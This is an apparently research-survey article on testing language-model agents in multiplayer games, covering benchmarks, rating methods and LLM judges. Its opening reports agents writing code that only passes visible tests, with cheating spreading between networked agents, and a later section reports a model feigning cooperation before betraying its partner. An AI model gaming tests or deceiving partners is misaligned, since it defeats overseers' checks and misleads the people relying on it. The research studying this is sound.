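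In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see unlabeled code from six neighbors' previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends on the task as well as the neighbors.

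Agents that work alone also show part of this tendency. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. A one-agent test with that sentence in its instructions would have shown that the model was willing to cheat, but it could not have shown cheating spread between agents.

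## How well existing environments support several players

A tester mostly needs to know five things about an environment: how many players can decide independently, whether they can talk, whether they can help or harm one another, whether people can play alongside the agents, and whether an agent's result depends on its co-players. The computer-controlled enemies in an ordinary video game do not count as players here, because a tester cannot replace them with a language model or a person.

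### Arcade games

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, originally supported only one player. In 2020 Justin Terry and Benjamin Black extended it to multiplayer games. Two to four agents can now play games such as Pong, Boxing and Warlords through PettingZoo. Most of these games are competitive and the players cannot talk, so the games can test whether an agent anticipates an opponent but not whether it can make a deal.

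Newer tests of language models on arcade games often go back to a single player. *AtariBench* (2026) runs nine models on 20 Atari games, one model at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, but specialized programs came first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. If two language models played each other at Pong, the result might mainly show which one played less clumsily.

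*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo et al., 2026) contains 5,734 small games by independent developers, more than 100 times as many as earlier collections. It excludes 25 games because they required several players. Keeping them would hardly have changed the collection, since they make up fewer than one in 200 games. Racing and fighting games remain, but the computer controls the opponent.

*RTSGameBench* (2026) uses real-time strategy games, in which players build armies and fight. In full games, the evaluated agent controls one player and the game's built-in programs control the others. People using the same interface won every full game against the two easier levels of program and 70% to 100% of games against the hardest, depending on the setting. The co-players affect the score only by setting the game's difficulty.

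### AI GameStore

Ying and colleagues' AI GameStore shows how a test can end up without other players even though nobody decided to leave them out. The project's aim is very broad. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games partly to prepare for life, so an AI system that could learn any game people might invent and enjoy would have something like human general intelligence. Their first 100 games are a small sample of those games.

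The candidate games were the 100 most popular in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries (7,500 entries), plus 500 independent games from Steam, an online game store. Games stayed in the pool only if they had at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged how suitable each game was. A suitable game took only a few minutes, had a numerical score, could run as a fairly simple web program and required little specialized knowledge.

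These rules disfavor social games, even though none of them is about the number of players. Poker, the example given of a game that requires too much knowledge, is also a game of bluffing. A few minutes is too short for players to earn a reputation or break an alliance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. A language model tested the program and fixed bugs, then a researcher played it and asked for changes, 4.7 times on average. Each game took about half an hour to make. Twenty-five people compared the adaptations with their originals and rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

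To set a human standard, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes, so about eleven people played each game. Seven models had the same two minutes of game time and three attempts per game. Each result became a percentage of the human median:

normalized score = 100 × model's score ÷ median human score

Ying and colleagues counted scores below 1 as 1 and scores above 10,000 as 10,000, then took the geometric mean over all 100 games. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, though an appendix table gives 8.26%. The differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

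The 8.5% figure is easy to misread, because the models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and did moderately well in most of the others. If the lowest possible score is 1, a model that scores nothing in 35 games and 25% of the human median in the other 65 has a geometric mean of 8.1%. If the lowest possible score were 0.1, its geometric mean would be 3.6%. The 8.5% therefore depends partly on an arbitrary minimum.

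Three of the researchers also rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of seven abilities. For social reasoning, a game scores 1 if the player benefits from noticing an enemy that patrols a platform. A false-belief task like the one about Sally's marble would score 4, and leading a negotiation among several parties would score 5. The 100 games averaged 0.50 for social reasoning. It was the main demand in only one game, where the models averaged 3.4% of the human median. This was the lowest average for any main demand, but it is very weak evidence because it comes from a single game.

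The models' ranking in games that required social reasoning correlated at 0.82 with their ranking on a question-and-answer test of theory of mind. This is limited support for the social ratings, because stronger models may simply have done better at everything. The ranking over all the games correlated at 0.94 with an index of general ability.

A designer can make these games somewhat more social without adding a player. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat walks along a platform. A volunteer proposed a version in which the cat chases the mouse on sight. The player would then have to consider what the cat can see, but still couldn't bargain with it.

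All seven models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. In Ying and colleagues' newest result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.46% on the ten public games, compared with 5.91% for Opus 4.5. They credit the better harness, Claude Code, but the model changed too, so either or both could explain the higher score. Their plans for the collection start with games that require long-term planning and "sophisticated multi-agent social reasoning".

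### Text games

Text games require no aiming or dodging, and players can usually talk to each other. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) listed 74 games in April 2025, with 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. Its detailed table has twelve games that can take three or more players, because it includes Secret Mafia, which the total leaves out.

| Number of players | Games |
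|---|---|
| 2–15 | Liar's Dice, Poker, Snake, Surround |
| 3–15 | Blind Auction, Character Conclave, Negotiation |
| 3–7 | Diplomacy |
| 3 or more | Pit |
| 4 | Codenames |
| 5–15 | Secret Mafia |
| 6 or more | Two Rooms and a Boom |

Eight of the twelve need at least three players. Pit, a trading game, was unfinished, and so were at least 16 of the two-player games, including the stag hunt.

Some of these games are much more social than others. Diplomacy depends on alliances, and Character Conclave has players hold a discussion with a limit on how many characters each can write. Snake and Surround take up to 15 players, but Guertler and colleagues label them only for spatial thinking and planning.

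People can play against the models on a website. The leaderboard combines all human players into one competitor called "Humanity", which is a convenient benchmark but mixes beginners with experts.

TextArena rates models on ten skills, including persuasion, bluffing and theory of mind. Each game is labelled with up to five skills, and a model's score for a skill is a weighted average of its results in the games with that label. Poker is labelled with persuasion, bluffing, theory of mind, planning and estimating uncertainty, so a model that calculates odds well will get a higher persuasion score even if it has never persuaded anyone. Results also depend on whether a model understands the format, and some reasoning models revealed their own cards or secret roles during play.

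Most other collections of text games support at most two players. Guertler and colleagues compared eight of them, which had 44 two-player games in total but only 8 for larger groups. Six of the collections had no games for more than two players, so they cannot test whether an agent can form a coalition.

### Crafting worlds

In Minecraft, people gather materials, make tools, build and fight in a shared world. Some research environments based on the game have several players. In VillagerBench, agents cooperate on tasks, and in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, an assistant helps another player build.

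Researchers who train agents by trial and error often prefer simpler and faster worlds, such as the single-player games Crafter and Craftax. Crafter, from 2021, reduces the survival part of Minecraft to a two-dimensional map with 22 achievements, including collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. Craftax, from 2024, runs the same game up to 250 times faster.

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) adapted Craftax for several players. They reasoned that AI systems will work among people who already know how to do things, and could learn by watching them. For example, an office robot could learn which bin takes which trash by watching where workers throw theirs. Most existing multi-agent environments tested cooperation or coordination, and few gave agents long, difficult goals of their own to pursue alongside others.

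In the new environment, Multi-Agent Craftax, each agent earns a point for each achievement and gains or loses a little as its health changes. Agents can use tables and furnaces that others have built, and the designer can let them attack one another. Agents can see nearby agents' belongings and health but cannot send messages. If two agents reach for the same block at once, the software picks one at random. This avoids the error in Cleanup, where the agents' numbering determined who went first. The simulator runs 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

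Ye and colleagues first tested whether agents learn from an expert. They trained an expert, then trained new agents alongside it. The new agents could see the expert throughout in some runs, only for the first 50 steps of each game in others, and never in the rest. The expert kept acting in the world even when the new agents could not see it, so its tools were available in every condition. Some agents were also trained to predict what they would observe of other players. The expert averaged 15.84 achievements per game.

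| New agent could see the expert | Ordinary training | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | – |
| For the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

A measure called cultural transmission combines these results:

cultural transmission = ½ × (*full* − *solo*) ÷ *expert* + ½ × (*half* − *solo*) ÷ *expert*

*Full* is the new agent's score when it sees the expert throughout, *half* is its score when it sees the expert for the first 50 steps, and *solo* is its score when it never sees the expert. *Expert* is the expert's own score. The result was −0.056 with ordinary training and −0.010 with the prediction task, each with a margin of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods do not learn effectively from others in this world.

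However, the agents had little to learn from this expert. Without seeing it, they averaged 15.44 achievements, only 0.4 fewer than the expert. An agent that copied the expert well enough to match it in both conditions would have had a cultural transmission score of 0.025, which is well within the margin of error. A fairer test would use a much better expert or much less experienced agents.

Agents did benefit from one another in a simpler way, though without intending to help. In groups of four that all learned from scratch, agents used their own crafting table less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked one of the four agents' tables at random. An agent gets no second reward for building another table, so it saves materials by using one that is already there. Agents in groups had similar overall scores to agents that trained alone, but were more likely to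 reach difficult achievements such as collecting coal.

Ye and colleagues then changed the incentives. When all four agents shared their rewards, they stayed closer together but completed fewer achievements, probably because each had more trouble telling which of its own actions had led to a reward. When agents gained a point for attacking and lost half a point for being attacked, they stayed farther apart and also completed fewer achievements. Rewarding agents for staying near each other kept them close, but they explored less and got less reward from the game itself. Agents need to see each other to learn by watching, but in this world what they could learn by staying close didn't make up for the exploration and reward they lost.

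### Homes and robots

Habitat 3.0, a simulator that Meta released in 2023, puts a robot and a simulated person in the same house. In one task, the robot has to find the person and follow them at a safe distance. In another, the two tidy the house together. A real person can control the simulated one with a keyboard and mouse or a virtual-reality headset, which many environments do not allow.

The robot has to adapt to someone else's movements, for example by keeping out of a narrow doorway. But the simulator has only two players, who do not talk and have no conflicting interests. The three flatmates could use a simulator like this to practice cleaning the flat, but not to practice settling a disagreement about who cleans it.

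### Generated video worlds

In a generated world, a model produces each new video frame from the earlier frames and the player's controls, without a conventional game program. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates such worlds from a text description and can sustain them for a few minutes. Both people and agents can act in them, but Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* lists interactions between several independent agents among the model's unsolved problems.

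Supporting several players is difficult because each needs a separate video, and the videos may not match. For example, after Ada takes out the bins, her video might show them on the street while Ben's still shows them in the kitchen. If Ben then accuses her of lying, the tester will record a quarrel that the software caused.

Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, in October 2026. The summary of *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, better physics, more natural human motion and steering by Gemini models, but not support for several players. Subscribers got access in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

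*Solaris* (2026) generates Minecraft scenes, including building, mining and fighting, from more than one player's viewpoint. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested *Solaris* and a similar model, Gamma-World, on 495 two-player cases. In one kind of case, one player places or destroys a block, and the other later returns to the spot. The model passes if both players see the change.

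Gamma-World averaged 21.39 out of 100 across ten abilities and Solaris averaged 20.88, while the real Minecraft engine averaged 91.69. A version of Solaris that generates each player's view separately scored 10.06, so generating the views together helps. But no model scored more than 8 on keeping changes in place. Memory did not cause all of these failures, because the models often moved a player too far or never carried out the building command. Whatever the cause, agents in such a world could not rely on a locked door staying locked or a gift staying where they left it.

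A promising remedy is to keep one record of the world and generate every player's video from it, much as ordinary online games do. In *MultiGen* (2026), a separate copy of the model generates each player's view, and all the copies read and update a shared memory. Three players met, fought and met again in real time, though only on a single map. *WorldCast* (2026) also generates each view on a separate machine, and the machines exchange the players' positions and information about the scene.

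*MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a generated version of Snake with 1,024 players for 10,000 steps. The number of players is impressive, but Snake is a very simple game. A test of social skill also has to keep track of who owns what and who did what to whom, and Snake requires little of this.

### The environments compared

The table applies the five questions to the main environments. "With extra software" means researchers have tools that let people play through a web browser, but the environment does not include them.

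| Environment | Version or date checked | Independent players | Can they talk? | Can they help or harm one another? | Can people join? | Do results depend on co-players? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AtariBench* | November 2026 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Multi-player Atari | 2020 | 2–4 | No | Mostly harm | With extra software | Yes |
| PlaySuite | October 2026 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| AI GameStore | First 100 games, 2026 | 1 | No | No | Only alone | No |
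| TextArena | April 2025 | 1–15 | In many games | Both | Yes | Yes, with two or more players |
| Crafter and Craftax | 2021 and 2024 | 1 | No | No | Only alone | No |
| Multi-Agent Craftax | September 2025 | 4 in the experiments | No | Both | With extra software | A little |
| Habitat 3.0 | 2023 | 2 | No | Mostly help | Yes | Yes |
| Genie 3 | March 2026 | 1 | No | No | Only alone | No |
| *MultiGen* | March 2026 | 3 in the demonstration | No | Mostly harm | Yes | Yes |

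TextArena comes closest to meeting all five requirements, though most of its games are for one or two players. The environments with pictures are much weaker, and none of those in the table combines three or more players with conversation.

Environments built for groups support several players better. Melting Pot has games for up to 16 players whose interests partly conflict, and AgentWorld has teams of up to 20 that can chat. Neural MMO, from 2019, puts large numbers of agents in one open world. The claim that existing environments support several players badly is fair for most arcade collections and generated worlds, but not for text games or environments built for groups. The group environments still have gaps, since Melting Pot's players cannot talk and AgentWorld's teammates all share the same goal.

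### Why support has stayed poor

Researchers have had suitable tools since at least 2019, when Yuhang Song and colleagues released Arena. It offered 35 multi-player games, a way to specify which agents share rewards and which compete, and trained agents that could serve as co-players. PettingZoo followed in 2020 and Melting Pot in 2021.

Environments with several players need more computing power and are harder to test with people. Each language model in a game has to read what the others write, and generated worlds need more hardware for each added player. *MultiGen* uses one A100, an expensive AI chip, per player. Human players also have to be scheduled together. The 106 people who tried AI GameStore could each play alone, whereas a four-player game needs four people at the same time.

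Slow models make it harder for people to share a game with them. Many of the models in AI GameStore took at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play, because the game paused while they reasoned. A person playing with them would have spent at least 18 minutes waiting.

Co-players also make scores harder to compare. AI GameStore can express every result as a percentage of the human median because people and models face the same game. If Ying and colleagues added co-players, they would have to give people and models the same ones, or ones of equal skill. They keep 90 of their games private so that developers cannot prepare for them, and would probably have to keep the co-players private too.

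Habit also matters, because the standard interface for training agents supports only one agent, and researchers who need many games in a short time turn to catalogs of mostly single-player games. PlaySuite's 25 discarded games suggest that relaxing the selection rules would not yield enough multiplayer games, and that someone has to write them. This is becoming much easier. If a researcher and a language model can rebuild a phone game in half an hour, they can probably add a second player fairly quickly. It will take them longer to work out what they can infer about either player from a score in the new game.

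## Turning group results into a measure of one agent

The result of a multi-player game depends on everyone who played, so a good agent can lose because of its partners. A single spoiler can also leave all the players with the same low score, which makes the spoiler look no worse than the others. A tester can run only some of the line-ups included in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula for social intelligence, and has to estimate the agent's own contribution from those.

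### Moving people between teams

Employers face the same problem when they try to judge one worker from a team's results. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, addressed it by putting each person in several randomly chosen teams. If teams keep doing better than expected when Ada joins them, she is probably the reason, because she is unlikely to get unusually good teammates every time.

Participants first worked alone on three kinds of problem: completing visual patterns, finding the highest value of a complicated function by entering guesses, and memorizing words, images and stories. Each then worked on similar problems in four different teams of three.

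1. Predict each team's score on each kind of problem from its members' individual scores on that kind of problem.
2. Subtract the prediction from the team's actual score, and average the difference over the three kinds of problem. Call this the team's surplus, T.
3. Average the surplus over all the teams that a person joined:

team player index = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄) ÷ 4

If Ada's four teams beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, her index is 0.2. The first step is needed because even a chess grandmaster who was a terrible teammate would improve any chess team's results.

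The experiment included 255 people in 343 teams. A person one standard deviation above average on the index raised a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same advantage in skill at the problem itself. Without the first step, the estimate would have been 0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.13. The index correlated weakly (0.16) with the eyes test described earlier, and not significantly with IQ, personality, age or gender. Teams with a good team player were more likely to use all their allotted time, so good team players may have raised their teammates' effort.

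One team per person would not have been enough, because a surplus could come from Ada, from a teammate or from how well the three of them got on. Even with four teams, each person's index is rather noisy, so Weidmann and Deming draw conclusions about how much people differ, not about which individuals are best. They also used the index to try to predict how 85 teams would do on a code-breaking problem that was not used to calculate it. Teams with a higher average index did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

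NBER's *Leadership Skills* points out that watching people in many randomly assigned groups is complicated and expensive. Testing language models this way is much easier. A tester can run the same model in hundreds of games without it remembering earlier ones, and can repeat a game with only one participant replaced.

### A rating from 928 games

Shoresh and colleagues used this freedom to compare eight language models in games for two to five players.

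| Game | What players have to do |
|---|---|
| Coalition | Form a group and agree on how to divide what it earns |
| Scheduler | Agree on one option when everyone prefers a different one |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Harvest a shared resource without destroying it |
| Survivor | Eliminate all the other players with limited ammunition |
| HUPI | Choose the highest whole number that nobody else chooses |

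In each round of the Communicate-Predict-Act method, the players exchange short messages in pairs, privately predict what each of the others will do, and then act at the same time. The rules treat all players alike, so no seat has an advantage. The researchers ran 928 games, almost half of the possible combinations of players, games and background stories.

They then gave each model a rating using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assumes that every player has a single strength, and that a player's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength:

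P(A beats B) = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, express the same idea on a different scale. Every 400 points of rating represent a tenfold difference in strength. If A's rating is *a* and B's is *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) ÷ 400))

GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 3 had the lowest, 1420. The difference is 183 points, and 10^(183 ÷ 400) is about 2.87, so the formula gives Mistral a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 2.87), or 26%, of earning a higher reward than GPT-5. In the games, Mistral did outperform GPT-5 about a quarter of the time.

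A gap of this size would matter to someone choosing a model, but the lower-ranked model can still often do better. The ranking also varied between games. GPT-5 came first in four of the five but only fourth in Scheduler, the game that depends most on compromise. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Spoilers and parallel games

Comparing players' rewards within a single game can mislead about who played well. Suppose three players fish in a lake, and each gets 10 tonnes if everyone shows restraint. If a greedy player replaces one of them and the fish stocks collapse, the greedy player gets 4 tonnes and the other two get 3 each. The greedy player came first in that game, but would have got 10 tonnes by showing restraint.

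Shoresh and colleagues therefore added comparisons between parallel games, which have the same rules, number of players and co-players, but a different model in one seat. In the fishing example, the restrained player's 10 tonnes is more than the greedy player's 4, so the comparison counts as a loss for the greedy player. Parallel games also allow comparisons between two models that rarely or never played together.

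Shoresh and colleagues' method is close to Weidmann and Deming's, because the tester changes one player and observes the difference. But Weidmann and Deming count the whole team's result, while Shoresh and colleagues count only the reward of the player in the changed seat. Their measure therefore gives no credit to an agent that gives up one tonne so that its partners can each gain three. AgentWorld's contribution measure instead works backward from a success to find the actions that led to it.

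Ratings also lose information when they turn rewards into wins and losses. In one of He and colleagues' games, Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants may offer an inspector a bribe to let their bags through. Inspectors earned 3.96 gold on average by taking a bribe and 3.16 by inspecting the bag. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold more than the inspector, and the game ranks players by gold. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o often took bribes and so fell behind the smugglers. The small Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked first.

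If the aim is to finish ahead of the other player, Qwen3-1.7B was right. But someone who sends an agent to sell a bicycle usually cares about the price, not whether the buyer got an even better deal. Rating agents by who earned more makes a mixed-motive game into a contest, and can penalize agents for accepting deals that benefit both sides.

### The same games without conversation

Shoresh and colleagues also ran the games without the message stage. The differences between the models became much smaller, and they took this as evidence that the games measure social skills and not only analytical ability.

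The comparison does show that the models' advantages depended largely on conversation, but it is less clear that they were purely social. A model that reads carefully and writes clearly will do better in almost any task involving messages, including one with no other players. Weidmann and Deming addressed a similar problem by first testing people alone. A tester could measure how well each model understands and summarizes messages before it joins a group.

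### Predicting results from behavior

A single rating predicted the results only modestly well. Shoresh and colleagues measured its accuracy with AUC, the probability that a method gives a player a better chance of winning in a comparison the player won than in one the player lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The ratings had an AUC of 0.67, and adding an adjustment for each model in each game raised it only to 0.69. The researchers then ignored which model was playing and measured what each player did during the game. GPT-5 Mini, a language model, was the judge for four of the seven measures.

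| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Theory of mind | How accurately the player predicted the others' actions |
| Predictability | How accurately the others predicted the player's actions |
| Influence | How much the player's messages changed the others' reasoning and actions, according to the judge |
| Amenability | How much the others' messages changed the player's reasoning and actions, according to the judge |
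| Assertiveness | How much the player's choices imposed costs on others |
| Planning | How well the player thought ahead, according to the judge |
| Learning | How well the player used earlier rounds, according to the judge |

These measures had an AUC of 0.75 when each counted equally in every game, and 0.82 when their weights could differ between games. The weights also seem to hold for other models, because Shoresh and colleagues set them using six of the eight models and tested them on games that included the other two.

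The rise from 0.67 to 0.82 still overstates the advantage of measuring behavior. The behavioral measures come from the same game whose result they predict, while a rating can be used to forecast a game before it starts. Some of the behavioral measures also come close to measuring the result itself. In Tragedy of the Commons, for example, assertiveness is the share of the available resource that a player takes, and a larger share directly raises that player's reward for the round. The 0.82 therefore describes how well behavior explains a result after the game. A fairer comparison would use each model's behavior in earlier games to predict the results of later ones.

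Such predictions might work reasonably well, because the models behaved fairly consistently. A model's scores on the seven measures had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own scores in other games, compared with −0.05 between different models in the same game. Changing the background story, for instance by replacing cowboys with pirates in Survivor, made little difference. Averaged over all games, a model's scores with one set of stories had a correlation of 0.8 with its scores with another set.

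### Why influence counted for more than theory of mind

When every game used the same weights, influence and predictability had the largest, followed by learning and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind had the smallest. Amenability counted against a player. Shoresh and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink.

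It makes sense that predictability helps in games that depend on agreement. In Scheduler, if Ada proposes Thursday and everyone expects her to choose it, the others can safely choose it too, and she gets her preferred day. A player who predicts others well but never proposes a day has to accept one that suits somebody else. Theory of mind may also have been too common to decide who won, because players who announce their plans and stick to them are easy for everyone to predict.

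Another possible explanation is how the scores are calculated. When only Ada and Ben play, Ada's predictability is the same number as Ben's theory of mind score, since both measure how accurately Ben predicted Ada. If the more predictable player tends to win, the better predictor must tend to lose. Data from two-player games therefore cannot show whether being predictable helps or being good at predicting hurts. The same is true of influence and amenability. Only larger games and parallel games can separate these effects.

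The result does not show that understanding others is unimportant, because the theory of mind score covers only explicit predictions of actions, which Shoresh and colleagues collected just before each decision. A player who works out what Ben wants and then makes him an offer he likes gets credit for that in the influence score.

### Ranking seven players at once

The Bradley-Terry model compares two players at a time, but *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ranks language models in a seven-player game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a public speech and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so a finalist who betrayed too many of them may lose their votes.

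Murphy used a version of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger groups. A player's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength of everyone in the game:

P(A wins) = A's strength ÷ (sum of all seven players' strengths)

The full model also covers second place, third place and so on. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares it to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. The first ball drawn is the winner, the next comes second, and stronger players are more likely to be drawn early. Murphy used only the winner of each game. This discards the order in which the other players left, so the ratings settle more slowly.

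In 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 had a strength of 5.64 and second-placed GPT-5.2 had 3.10. Against six opponents with a strength of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 ÷ 11.64, or 48%, of its games. It won 68 of 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected by chance.

Murphy's method also gives a range for each strength. GPT-5.5's probably lies between 3.73 and 7.97. GPT-5.4 Pro played only one game and lost it, so its range runs from 0.02 to 3.35, which covers almost every strength from very weak to second best. Its average estimate of 0.89 put it in 20th place, but the ranking alone doesn't show that this place is almost meaningless.

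The rating model assumes that a player's strength does not depend on who else is playing, but Murphy's data cast doubt on this. When the finalists came from different developers, a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get the vote of a juror from the same developer than that of a juror from another developer. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and not statistically significant among Anthropic's. The players had anonymous labels, so the jurors may have been responding to a familiar style of argument. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, which may have helped GPT-5.5 with the jury. This probably does not explain its first place, because its lead is large, but its rating would probably be lower in a pool with fewer OpenAI models.

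### Grading actions, reasoning and messages separately

Another way to isolate one player's contribution is to grade the player's actions, stated reasons and messages. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 model setups and 50 people in 24 games, from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Fixed rules scored the actions. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the reasons players gave for their decisions. A language-model judge also sorted each message into one of 15 types, such as a promise, a threat or small talk, and the message score reflected whether the messages worked and whether the player's actions matched them.

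The table gives average scores out of 100 for the hardest group of games, which involve hidden information and depend more on language.

| | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| **Gemini 3 Deep Think** | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| **GPT-5 Pro** | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
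| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale** | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| **People** | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The three models built or set up for long reasoning had the best reasoning scores and the worst message scores in the table, a pattern Xie and colleagues call "overthink-undercommunicate". The two Gemini rows give the clearest comparison, because both are for the same underlying model and only the second had extended thinking turned on. With extended thinking, the reasoning score was 6.5 points higher, but the message score was 13.2 points lower and the actions were slightly worse. This fits Shoresh and colleagues' finding that influence mattered more than planning.

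The averages in the table only partly support another of Xie and colleagues' conclusions, that people were much more consistent than the models across the three scores. It holds for the reasoning models, but Claude Opus 4.5's three scores are within 2.1 points of one another, while the people's differ by up to 7.2.

Grading an agent's actions, reasoning and messages separately can reveal a change that its actions alone don't show. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1, for example, played a prisoner's dilemma that both knew would last ten rounds. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and betrayed its partner in the last one, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate. Kimi's actions gave little warning, scoring 95 in the first three rounds and 93 in the next six. But the judge's score for self-interest in its reasoning rose from 34 to 63 and then 94, while the score for commitment in its messages fell from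 79 to 55 and then 22. Kimi kept sounding friendly but avoided promising anything about the last round.

A developer could use such warning signs if the model's written reasons are related to its decision. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice, so they treat the reasoning score as a grade for the stated reasons only. A model that claims to be cooperative and then betrays its partner is still worth flagging.

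### When poor navigation hides social reasoning

A player can also fail socially for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game like *Among Us*. Crew members walk around a building and complete tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the tasks and eliminate crew members. All players periodically vote on whom to remove. A crew member that spends the game walking into a wall will see very little of what the impostors do, so a poor vote is weak evidence about its social reasoning.

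The researchers first ran the game with seven crew members and no impostors. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed only about half of its tasks. They then added a conventional route-finding program that suggested each player's next move. With this program, GPT-OSS-120B completed all its tasks, and every other model improved substantially.

With the aid still on, Shindo and colleagues put two impostors among five crew members. Crew members voted for an impostor 29.9% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from choosing at random among the six other players. In a separate test, increasing the number of rooms from 4 to 16 lowered task performance from 0.46 to 0.30, but voting accuracy stayed close to chance. Poor navigation had therefore hidden the agents' weakness at identifying impostors but had not caused it.

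However, the game may provide too little evidence. The players cannot talk, so a crew member has to judge the others by how they move. In 15.7% of votes, the crew members had no useful observations. Before blaming the models for all the wrong votes, a tester would need to know how well a perfect reasoner could do with the same observations. The models were also fairly small, at 14 to 120 billion parameters.

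Even with the planning aid, the game's Elo ratings are a poor measure of detective work. Llama 3.1 was the best at identifying impostors, at 32%, but ranked fourth of six as a crew member. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first, probably because it was the best at finishing tasks, which is another way for a crew to win. Impostors won about 93% of all games, so the ratings depend on a small number of crew victories. Shindo and colleagues attribute this imbalance mainly to poor navigation and planning, but acknowledge that the game's settings, such as how often impostors can strike, may also favor the impostors.

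He and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rating each side of a game separately. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to join and sabotage missions, GPT-5 Mini had the highest rating of the ten models on the loyal side (1296) but an average rating as a spy (1076). A single rating would not have separated its skill at detecting deception from its skill at deceiving.

### Errors by language-model judges

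Several of these measures depend on a language model's judgment. Random errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is, which may be one reason planning had so little weight in Shoresh and colleagues' results. Consistent errors are worse, because they can favor one model over another. GPT-5 Mini judged games that included the larger GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded reasoning in a test it also played in.

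The simplest check is to use a second judge. Shoresh and colleagues compared 25,847 of GPT-5 Mini's grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, with those of a Qwen model. The two gave the same grade 54% of the time and were within one point of each other 81% of the time. Two judges who chose among the four grades at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time, so the 81% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Two judges can also share the same bias, so their grades still need to be checked against people's, which Shoresh and colleagues had not yet done. Xie and colleagues, who had three experts annotate 200 episodes, report strong agreement between the experts and their judge, with most disagreements over borderline types of message. Their main findings also held with a different judge.

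Judges are much better at recognizing who won. He and colleagues had a language model grade players on the seven Sotopia dimensions described earlier. When it compared two players from the same game, it favored the one with the better result 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Its ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.98 with the Elo ranking. But the winner is usually fairly obvious from the record of a game, and software can identify the winner for less money. A judge is most useful for questions that the rules cannot settle, such as whether a message changed someone's mind, and its success at recognizing winners is weak evidence that it answers those questions well.

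### Cycles and changing pools

A single rating per agent assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock, paper, scissors if one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and the third always plays scissors. Each agent wins half its matches, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance for each side in every match, even though every result is certain.

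Social games can produce similar cycles. A bully may beat a pushover, and the pushover may do well with a fair-minded partner who refuses to deal with bullies. Shoresh and colleagues considered the possibility that social intelligence works this way and tried replacing the single rating with up to seven hidden attributes per model. Accuracy hardly improved, with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.70. This is evidence against large differences in the ranking between games, but it does not rule out cycles within a game, because their formula still adds up each model's attributes to a single total for each game. To find a cycle, a tester has to look at the results for each pair of models, which they also publish.

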